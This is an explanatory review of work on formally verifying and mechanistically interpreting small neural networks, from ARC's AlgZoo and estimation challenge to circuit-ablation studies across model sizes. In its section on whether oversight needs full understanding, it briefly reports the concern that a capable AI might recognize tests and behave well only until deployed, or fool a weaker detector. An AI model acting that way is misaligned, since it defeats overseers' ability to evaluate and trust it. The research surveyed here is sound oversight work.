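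Bhattacharjee and colleagues also show when a chip's arithmetic matches exact arithmetic. Most of the written weights are small whole numbers or simple binary fractions. 32-bit arithmetic makes no rounding errors, whatever the order of the additions, if the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to no more than 16,777,216 times the smallest unit the layer uses. This guarantee doesn't apply in the lower-precision modes that many AI chips offer. In 16-bit arithmetic, for instance, a network that measures distances in a maze starts to go wrong after 684 steps.

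The certificates also show where each network stops working. The shortest-path network is exact for distances up to 4,096. As predicted, its first mistake on a chain of links of length 5 came at link 820, where the distance reaches 4,100. Outside their domains, the networks give wrong answers without signaling an error. The chemistry network, which counts hydrogen atoms, reports zero for an atom with an impossible number of bonds, and the day-of-week network returns a weekday even for a date that doesn't exist. Users can catch such cases with a simple check on the input or output.

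To test whether the method works on unfamiliar problems, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new specifications with random details. The first attempts at 25 of them proved exact, and the other five, all tax schedules, came within 11 cents at every whole-dollar income. The researchers acknowledge that for a rule used on its own "the program itself is simpler." A written network makes sense when a device can only run networks, or when a larger model needs an exact component. Each of these tasks has a complete set of rules, which makes the proofs possible but also means ordinary software could perform it.

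In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) attempted the harder task of proving facts about one behavior inside a model trained on general text: closing a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The model is about the size of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Somani had to change it substantially before a solver could handle it, replacing its smooth functions with piecewise linear ones, removing the layers that rescale values, and substituting short, human-readable programs for the attention heads (the parts that move information between words) in the circuit for this behavior.

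The final circuit has three connections, and the solver verified it on 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds. The circuit chooses the right quotation mark every time, ignores irrelevant changes to the text, and keeps its answer under small disturbances to its last internal values. Each connection matters for at least some prompts. Running the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to show that the answers are right, so the solver's main contribution is the guarantee about disturbances, which could take infinitely many values. The proof compares only the two quotation marks, so the model might still prefer some other word. It also applies only to the modified model and assumes exact arithmetic.

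Matching brackets requires the same procedure with different symbols, but Somani could get an exact circuit for it only by keeping all 144 attention heads. He concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify." His result covers a tiny set of inputs compared with the card-number network's, and it took far more work. The behavior was as narrow as any task in *Spec2Weights*, but the model had learned it from general text, along with everything else it could do.

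### What there is to prove

All of these proofs need a specification, and many narrow tasks don't have one. Bollig gives the example of a network that recognizes animals. To prove it correct, someone would have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. Reading X-rays is a narrow task with standardized images, but nobody can write a formula that separates the pixels of a healthy lung from those of a diseased one.

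Researchers therefore prove properties that they can state. The most common is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. These changes are often tiny. In the vision-transformer benchmark, each color value can change by one step on a scale of 255. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Each proof also covers only images very close to one known image. Researchers obtained 125 such proofs for the vision transformers, although the models mislabel about four in ten unaltered test images. A hospital could have proof that faint noise won't change the reading of a particular X-ray and still not know whether the reading is right.

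Some narrow tasks allow more informative properties. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of their specifications require the estimate to move in the expected direction when certain sensor readings change, and others require it to fall within a given range under given conditions. Six of the seven tools answered all 62 questions. For networks that plan the flow of electricity through a grid, the specifications limit how far a plan may break physical constraints, such as the capacity of each line. Bollig adds fairness, meaning that a decision about credit or a job doesn't depend on sensitive features. Properties like these rule out certain errors, but they are far from guaranteeing that a network is correct. For example, a network that gave every aircraft part the same remaining lifetime would be perfectly robust, even though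 it would be wrong about most parts.

Even robustness is hard to specify for text. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP are supposed to recognize when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot, or asks for medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes this list as input. To represent rewordings, the designers generated variations of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers. The winner proved 433 of these boxes safe and found counterexamples in the other 647. A counterexample may be harmless, though, because a point inside a box need not correspond to any real sentence. A proof may also not cover the sentence a user types, because a genuine rewording may fall outside the box.

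Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI," a research program whose supporters include Bengio and Tegmark, reply that developers could avoid having to define dogs or diseases by writing a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, specifying which outcomes are unacceptable, and proving that the system avoids them according to the model. ARCH-COMP does this on a small scale, with equations of motion as the model and a collision as the outcome to avoid. The approach can also work with cameras. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using images. The designers placed an image generator in front of the network, so that the input is four numbers describing the aircraft's position and surroundings, and six of the seven tools solved every problem. The results apply to the real aircraft only to the extent that the generated images resemble what its camera would capture.

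This reply is persuasive for drones and spacecraft, because engineers already have good equations for how they move. It is much less persuasive for X-rays. The outcome to avoid is a missed disease, so the model would have to specify how each disease appears in an image, which is close to the definition nobody could write in the first place. Advocates expect AI to help build such models, but people would still need a way to check that the models were accurate.

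## Attempts to explain tiny networks completely

Unlike formal verification, mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the procedure that a network's weights carry out. If small models are easier to understand, researchers should be able to explain the smallest ones completely. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the nonprofit Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, tests this idea. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest has about a tenth as many as one collision-avoidance network. The largest one that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have also put substantial effort into one with 432 but don't understand it.

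### What counts as an explanation

Researchers can easily disagree about whether they have understood a network, so the Alignment Research Center uses a numerical test. An explanation has to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy that is deduced from the weights, not found by running the network on random examples and averaging the results. The center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs someone has tried. Someone relying on sampling would infer that it outputs 1 on almost all inputs. Someone deducing an estimate can take account of those hundred results, but can't assume anything about the other inputs until they find a reason the network would treat them the same way.

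Some deductive estimates are worthless. For example, anyone could guess that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time without examining its weights. The center therefore grades estimates in two ways. The simpler one compares an estimate's squared error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because, if a network is right about 95% of the time, 10,000 random trials typically measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

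The stricter method, surprise accounting, counts a coincidence with odds of 1 in 2^k as k bits of surprise. It adds up the surprise from every check in the explanation that could have come out differently, plus any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains given the explanation. The optimization done in training is also measured in bits, based on how rare such good weights are among all possible weights. The center considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization.

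### A network with ten parameters

The networks that the center has studied most are recurrent networks that read a sequence one number at a time and find the position of the second-largest. The smallest reads just two numbers, x0 and then x1, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It has two hidden nodes, with two weights from the input, four between the hidden nodes and four to the outputs. Each position has one output, and the network's answer is the position with the larger output.

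The researchers also built a perfect version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. After the first number, its hidden nodes hold ReLU(x0) and ReLU(−x0). After the second, they hold

ReLU(x1 − x0) and ReLU(x0 − x1).

The output for the first position is the first of these values minus the second, or x1 − x0. The output for the second position is x0 − x1. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the outputs are 2 and −2, so the network correctly identifies the first number as the smaller one.

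The trained network follows the same plan with less tidy weights. Its second output minus its first always has the form a0·x0 − a1·x1, where a0 and a1 are positive and depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four of the regions, the coefficients can't produce a wrong answer. The other two contain the line x0 = x1, where the correct answer changes. In those two regions, a0 and a1 agree to about one part in 2,048, so the line where the network changes its answer is tilted very slightly from the correct one.

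The tilt is about half of 1/2,048 of a radian, and it creates two thin wedges of wrong answers, one on each side of the origin. Together the wedges take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π radians in a full circle. The inputs come from a bell curve that favors no direction, so the wedges' share of the circle is also the error rate:

1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

The calculated error rate is very close to the measured one. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

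The explanation also passes the stricter test. Checking the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four takes 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four safe regions takes another 4 bits, and checking that the coefficients are nearly equal takes 11 bits in each of the other two regions. The total is about 40 bits. The researchers find this a plausible estimate of how much optimization training needed, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

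However, the explanation requires checking every region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with sequence length. For a much longer sequence, the surprise would exceed the number of bits needed to write down the weights, which is the most optimization that training could have used.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network reads three numbers, has four hidden nodes and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries among the weights. Their estimate is about as efficient as sampling, and they are less certain that they fully understand this network. They did learn enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

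The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden nodes and is right 95.3% of the time. There are too many regions to check one by one, so the researchers looked for nodes with recognizable jobs. They found a pair, neurons 2 and 4, that together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, after some rescaling, the pair approximately computes

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
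new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4),

where x is the latest number. Suppose the sequence is 3, 5, 4. The pair starts at (0, 0) and becomes (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). The sum is always the largest number so far, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one, so it is zero when the latest number is the largest. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same, except that one leaves out the second-to-last number and the other leaves out the third-to-last. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The researchers used this idea to hand-build a network that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn. It is 99% accurate but needs 22 hidden neurons.

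That accounts for five of the trained network's 16 nodes. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained nodes to nodes in their own version. Their descriptions of the five are approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated nodes. More importantly, the researchers have no adequate deductive estimate of the 95.3%. They would consider even matching random sampling a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection, including this one.

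### Progress since January 2026

Two readers on the discussion forum LessWrong replied with partial analyses of the 432-parameter network. One found that the largest and second-largest numbers so far, weighted by how long ago the largest appeared, account for about 99% of the variation in the signals reaching four of the nodes. The other, Martin Keane, found that the hidden values follow a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and that the output layer converts a point on the spiral into a position. When he set all but the two largest numbers to zero, the network made no mistakes, which suggests that the other eight numbers cause its errors.

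Someone replying to Keane asked whether he could turn his account into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing from the weights the patterns he had observed by running the network. Keane answered that he was getting close and posted a method that treats the calculation as a series of linear steps once you know which ReLUs are on. He wasn't sure that the method met the challenge.

The center has moved to untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes estimation from the weights of trained networks as "challenging, even for tiny models." The center plans to solve the problem for random weights first and then adapt the solution to each step of training. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the first part is possible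 for some networks. Without running the network, their method calculates the average of each node's values, how those values vary together, and further statistics called cumulants, one layer after another. On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, the method beat sampling for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

These networks have hundreds of thousands of parameters, far more than anything in AlgZoo, and the method works better as they get wider. Each node in a wide random network adds up many small, almost unrelated contributions, so its values roughly follow a bell curve, which a few statistics describe well. Extra layers make the estimate worse because the remaining errors build up. Training can make the contributions depend on one another in complicated ways. This is a large part of why a trained network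 with 432 parameters can be harder to analyze than a random one a thousand times its size.

The center then set up a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants submitted a program that received the weights of a random network and had to predict each node's average value within a fixed computation budget. They could use any method, including sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 nodes, and the best methods were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organizers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 nodes for the second phase, partly to give the center's approach a better chance. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026.

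The change seems to have worked. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, who ranked around tenth in September, reported that methods like Wu and colleagues' scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on the new networks. (The score combines squared error with the computation used.) But good scores don't always come from understanding. The first-phase entrant jamesrahenry reports that two teams independently found that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 makes the result three times better, though nobody had been able to derive that number.

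### Adding on a clock and finding a maximum

Researchers have had more success with some other small networks. AlgZoo's announcement mentions earlier attempts to fully understand networks that balance brackets, do modular addition or carry out more general group operations, such as combining two rotations of a shape into one. The center still thinks the field is far from fully understanding its own models.

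Modular addition is the best-known case. It is addition that wraps around, as when three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied small networks that add numbers on a circle of 59 positions. Earlier work had found that such a network represents each number as an angle, adds the two angles and reads off the position where the total lands. To add angles α and β, the network can use the identity

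cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

which requires multiplication. Transformers can multiply with their attention mechanism, which weights some values by others.

Gross and colleagues' explanations go further because they support proofs about a network's accuracy. Their main networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller whole number and then copies the number with the most weight. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and all learned this mechanism. The networks are right 99.92% of the time on average. The accuracy that a proof can guarantee depends on how much computation the proof uses.

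| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs every possible input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Intermediate | The network's division into separate paths, and the fact that order hardly matters | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Short | The full explanation of the mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The intermediate proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses them to bound the rest. The short proof is another 16 times shorter but loses 25 points. Some proofs of about the same length guarantee almost nothing, because they use cruder bounds for the parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. Brute force was feasible only for sequences of up to four numbers.

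The short proof has to allow for the worst combination of unexplained errors. The kind of estimate the Alignment Research Center wants can assume that errors with no known connection will mostly cancel, so it is more realistic but not a guarantee. The networks written from a specification in *Spec2Weights* avoid the problem because their weights have few unexplained parts.

### Several explanations for one task

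Zhong and colleagues also found that networks trained on the same sums can learn different algorithms. Networks with ordinary attention learned the clock method. When the researchers held the attention constant so that it couldn't help with multiplication, the networks learned a procedure the researchers call the pizza, which begins by finding the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle.

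A 12-hour clock face shows why this works. On it, 2 and 4 add to 6, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 3. 8 and 10 also add to 6, once 12 is subtracted, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 9. Both points are on the straight line from 3 to 9, as is the halfway point of every other pair that adds to 6. The network therefore only has to identify which line the point is on. It can treat the two ends alike by taking an absolute value, without multiplying anything.

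The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because the halfway point is then at the center of the clock, where all the lines meet. Some networks compensate by running several imperfect versions at once and combining their answers. Others use more complicated procedures that don't involve circles. Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention can switch it from the clock method to the pizza method. A correct explanation of one network could therefore be wrong for another, even if both had the same training data and gave the same answers.

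A single network can also have several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three nodes to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

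The network was small enough for the researchers to test every candidate. They found many circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and several consistent interpretations of what the nodes in each circuit represent. They also started with two possible algorithms and looked for their intermediate steps inside the network. To test a match, they changed an internal value and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in more than one place. These are standard tests in interpretability research, so an auditor who stopped at the first explanation to pass them wouldn't know that incompatible ones would have passed too.

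Smaller networks may vary more in how they solve the same task. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four memory, timing and navigation tasks and compared networks that had reached the same performance from different random starting points. When they held the style of learning constant, larger networks were more alike in their weights, internal activity and behavior on sequences twice as long as those in training. Harder tasks made the internal activity more alike but the weights more different. Penalties that push weights toward zero or simplify the pattern of connections made networks more alike in all three respects.

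If separate training runs produce similar networks, an explanation is more likely to still apply after retraining, though the network is no easier to explain. A company that retrains a small model every month may need a new explanation each time. But this varies by task, since all 151 of Gross and colleagues' networks learned the same mechanism.

### Whether oversight needs this much

Oversight arguably doesn't require full understanding. Anyone can measure the 432-parameter network's accuracy by running it a few thousand times, which takes a laptop less than a second, and can check any one of its answers by looking at ten numbers. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar view, that an explanation need only help people predict or change what a network does. On that view, it doesn't matter if several incompatible explanations pass.

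The Alignment Research Center accepts part of this. It now concentrates on matching random sampling, which it considers easier than full understanding, and it says that partial success could have practical benefits. *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, if an algorithm can use it to make accurate estimates.

The center's main answer is that sampling can't measure very rare failures. Suppose a disaster happens only if three unrelated things go wrong at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The disaster then has a probability of 10^−18, so seeing it once would take about 10^18 random trials. Someone who knew how the system was built could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million trials, and multiply them. In Wu and colleagues' random networks, too, their method's advantage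 over sampling grew as events became rarer. The center also worries that a highly capable system might recognize a test and behave well until it was in real use.

This is a good reason to want better methods for powerful general models, but a weaker reason to demand full explanations of small, narrow ones. When a network has few inputs and a precise specification, the verifiers described in the previous section can often prove that a failure never happens, which is better than estimating that it is rare. Such a network is also unlikely to distinguish a test from real use.

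Narrow tasks make the center's approach easier to apply. Estimating how often a model fails requires a definition of failure and a description of the inputs the model will receive. Wu and colleagues give board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where both can be written down exactly. For a general model, the center suggests using other AI models to build a detector that judges whether an output is catastrophic, but acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. The task of finding the second-largest number needs no such detector, and its inputs have a simple mathematical description, but the 432-parameter network that performs it is still unexplained.

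## Interpretability results compared across model sizes

Researchers can't yet explain AlgZoo's 432-parameter network, so with language models they usually attempt something more modest, such as finding the circuit that completes a repeated phrase. If small models are easier to understand, these circuits should be easier to find in smaller versions of a language model. Recent comparisons only partly support that prediction.

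### Why larger models should be harder to read

A larger model has more parts to examine. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, while Mistral 7B, with about 56 times as many parameters, has 1,024. Researchers usually learn what a part does by changing or removing it and watching the output, so more parts mean more experiments. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists this added work as a barrier to analyzing the largest models.

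Removing part of a model to see what it does can give misleading results when other parts compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer from a language model caused another layer to compensate. A researcher who removes an important part may see little change and conclude that it did nothing. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare a language model to a jury whose members come and go, because several groups of mechanisms could each produce the same output and no single group is indispensable. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation across model sizes and families, so the problem isn't unique to large models.

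The other obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "past tense" or "inside a quotation." A layer with two nodes has two dimensions, so it could represent two features with one node each. To store three, it can represent them as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the point given by the two nodes' values lies along that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, which gives the correct result. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together. Each node also helps represent several features, which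 makes the nodes hard for a person to interpret.

Larger models have more dimensions, so superposition may not get worse with size. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that it persists because larger models also learn more features. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to undo superposition. They rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary, where each entry ideally corresponds to one feature. The paper's evidence is that larger models need larger dictionaries.

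Shrinking a layer can also cause superposition. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward block (the part that processes each word separately) to be active at a time. Most of the neurons they examined had one recognizable role. They then trained an ordinary block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these blocks. The smaller block did nearly the same job, but its neurons were much harder to interpret. Each one drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, and one combined parts of the body, verbs that follow "they" and expressions of time.

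### Removing attention heads

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), an early test on a large model, studied how Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The standard techniques still worked, and they identified a small set of components that pick the letter of the correct answer. Some of these components, called attention heads, seemed to represent an answer's position in the list. But when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. The study didn't include a smaller model for comparison, so it couldn't show whether the model's size was the reason.

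In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. The families use different kinds of attention. An attention head compares a query from the current word with a key from each earlier word, then copies a value from the words that match best. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share each set of keys and values (seven heads in the 7-billion-parameter model).

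Venkatesh tested three tasks. The first was to complete a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. The second, induction, was to notice that a token had appeared earlier in a random sequence and repeat the token that followed it. The third was to recall facts, such as the capital of France. For each task, he removed attention heads one at a time, roughly in order of importance, until performance had fallen by 80%.

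| Model | Attention heads in total | Removed for names | Removed for induction | Removed for facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 5 | No working circuit found | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Size has no consistent effect within the Pythia family. The largest model needs more removals than the middle one on every task, but the smallest needs the most for names and facts. The smallest model keeps more than a fifth of its performance on facts until 135 of its 144 heads are removed, so it hardly has a distinct circuit for that task. The results for facts also depend on which facts are tested. The table uses facts that every model in a family knows. When Venkatesh instead used all the facts that each model knew, the largest Pythia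 model needed only 4 removals instead of 93.

The difference between the families is much more consistent. Venkatesh attributes it to grouped-query attention, because damage to one shared set of keys and values affects every head that uses it. Many large models now use this kind of attention to save memory, so he suggests they may be easier to analyze than researchers assume.

His experiment can't establish that attention is the cause, as he acknowledges. The families also differ in training data, training methods and how they divide text into tokens, and he worded the factual questions differently for each family. A proper test would train otherwise identical models with and without shared keys and values. Sharing also complicates the count, since removing one shared set in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model disables part of seven heads at once.

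The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many heads must be removed to destroy factual recall in the smallest Qwen model. The figure is one in the table but eight in the text. Venkatesh uses the figure of eight to argue that recall suddenly comes to depend on a single head somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If the table is right, recall depends on a single head at both sizes, although its location changes. Removing every head in the first layer lowers accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by more than 90% in the other two.

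Treating these counts as a measure of understanding has a more basic problem. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer, which feeds every later one. Removing it might ruin the circuit's input without revealing how the circuit works. Venkatesh's controls show that heads in other layers matter less, but they don't rule this out. Finding a critical head might help someone disable a behavior, but an auditor would still need to know what the head computes.

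*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports much smaller induction circuits in the Pythia family. Xu looked for heads that attend to the token after the earlier match, then removed them all together. Removing two heads was enough to disrupt induction in Pythia 160M, where Venkatesh found no working circuit. The 410-million-parameter version required removing 11 heads, but in the 1-billion-parameter version, removing only 3 eliminated 94% of accuracy. The two studies measured damage differently, and a model can stop ranking the right token first while still giving it a fairly high probability. Xu's models also did badly on the task before any heads were removed. The best of these three got fewer than 100 of 2,000 sequences right, so the percentages are based on few correct answers. At least for induction, the number of heads found seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

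### Tracing single predictions

Attention heads are large units, and each can do several jobs. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counted smaller components: single neurons in the feed-forward blocks and single channels of the attention heads. He applied one method to twelve models from eight organizations, ranging from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. (He left out Pythia because its layers have a different arrangement.)

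Oskin's counts are far lower than the usual ones because he measures components against the net score, after opposing contributions cancel. Suppose two components add 6 and 4 to the score of the predicted word, while a thousand others each add or subtract 0.1, in equal numbers. The net score is 10, and the two large components account for all of it. The usual method ignores the signs, so the total becomes 110, and reaching 90% of that takes 892 components. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, Oskin's method reduces the count from about 210,000 to 191. He regards the canceling contributions as housekeeping. A skeptic could reply that contributions against a word are part of the reason the model chose it over another, but his experiments give the smaller counts some support. In all twelve models, removing between 8 and 64 of the top components typically changes the prediction, while removing the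 same number at random almost never does.

| Model | Parameters | Components carrying 90% of a prediction | Components in a full trace | Full trace as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 81 | 984 | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 71 | 2,406 | 1.7% |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 76 | 3,483 | 2.1% |
| Gemma-3 | 1 billion | 208 | 3,224 | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 162 | 3,726 | 1.2% |
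| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 191 | 8,602 | 1.4% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 330 | 11,114 | 1.9% |

The number of components that directly carry a prediction grows much more slowly than model size. It also varies widely between models of the same size. Gemma-3 needs 2.7 times as many as OLMo-2, about the same ratio as between the largest and smallest Qwen2.5 models in the table.

A full trace, which follows each component back to whatever it depends on, is less encouraging. It stays between about 1% and 3% of the model, but a person would have to read 11 times as many components in Mistral as in GPT-2. Even GPT-2's 984 would take a long time to read, and they explain only one predicted word. Oskin also searched for the smallest set of components that could produce a prediction with everything else at that position switched off. Two were often enough in the largest models, but the rest of the network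 kept running at earlier words, where much of the computation may happen. At least 79% of the components in these sets appeared in only one of the predictions he studied, so explaining one prediction does little to explain another.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The same kinds of attention heads let each model learn labels from examples in its prompt. The larger models used more heads for this task, and the contribution of the most important one fell from 22% to 15%. Researchers might therefore be able to use an explanation of the small model to decide what to look for in a larger one, though they would have to locate the heads again.

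Different circuits in the same model can also be equivalent. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for circuits that copy a sequence. They extracted 75 circuits, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections but worked about equally well on both kinds. Even repeated searches under the same conditions gave different circuits. Méloux and colleagues had found many valid circuits in a network with six hidden nodes, and the same problem evidently occurs in models with a billion parameters.

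Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits raised their apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. The test keeps every outgoing connection from the selected parts, including those the circuit is supposed to leave out, which inflates the result.

A poor model can look easier to interpret than a good one. Oskin trained the same small model eight times, and three of the runs failed. He scored how well each neuron's weights identify the words that activate it, and the failed models scored 41% to 49%, while the successful ones scored 34% to 38%. A small model could likewise look easier to interpret than a large one if it does less.

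Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that findings from simplified tasks and small models may not carry over to real use. Many studies examine only the next token, whereas people use language models to produce long answers. The size comparisons above have this limitation, and none includes a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Models designed to be readable

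Architecture clearly affects readability when everything else is kept the same. Oskin trained versions of his small model with the same size, data and training schedule, changing only the function inside each neuron. The usual function, GELU, sometimes gives a lower output for a higher input. Replacing it with the sigmoid, which always rises with its input, increased the readability score from 34–38% to 67–71% with little change in the quality of the model's predictions. This controlled comparison is stronger evidence than the one between Pythia and Qwen. However, the sigmoid also made it harder to correct the model by adding new associations.

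In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. This gives each neuron few connections, so it can't easily take part in many unrelated computations. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

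The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Somani's exact circuit for matching brackets needed every attention head, but Gao and colleagues found a much smaller mechanism for a related task, closing nested lists. This mechanism averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

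If that explanation is right, adding more items to a nested list should dilute the average until the model closes the list with too few brackets. Nobody had looked for this mistake before, but the full model made it, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure on new inputs is a harder test of an explanation than reproducing known answers.

In this experiment, widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it predict code more accurately and made its circuits smaller. A wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron can have fewer of them. An inspector might therefore prefer a large, sparse model to a small, dense one.

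So far, Gao and colleagues have found it difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These models also require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and the researchers don't expect them to match the most capable systems. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand took about a day, even though the researchers had chosen tasks that looked simple. The extra computation and labor might be acceptable for a narrow tool that doesn't need much general ability, but nobody has shown that the circuits for a useful job would be as clear as the one for closing quotation marks.

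Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active neurons rather than the number of weights. To measure readability, they had a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to guess whether other passages would activate it. OpenAI researchers introduced a similar method in 2023, using GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, but it worked poorly on larger models. On Korznikov and colleagues' test, random guessing scores 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 0.67 for an ordinary model with as many neurons. The number of neurons therefore explains little of the improvement. If anything, wider ordinary models scored slightly higher than narrower ones.

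The sparse model's circuits were also compact. For 14 of 15 test prompts, at most 50 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's confidence in the next word, and the median was 12. But the model has only five layers and writes simple stories, so its neurons respond to things like loud noises and planning verbs, and it contains little abstract reasoning to explain.

The researchers knew what the sparse model's neurons contributed, so they could check whether a sparse autoencoder would recover them. The average similarity was only 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to imitate what a block does instead of reconstructing its output, reached 0.71. An autoencoder's dictionary can therefore reproduce a layer's activity well without matching the units that produced it, even in a small model built to be readable.

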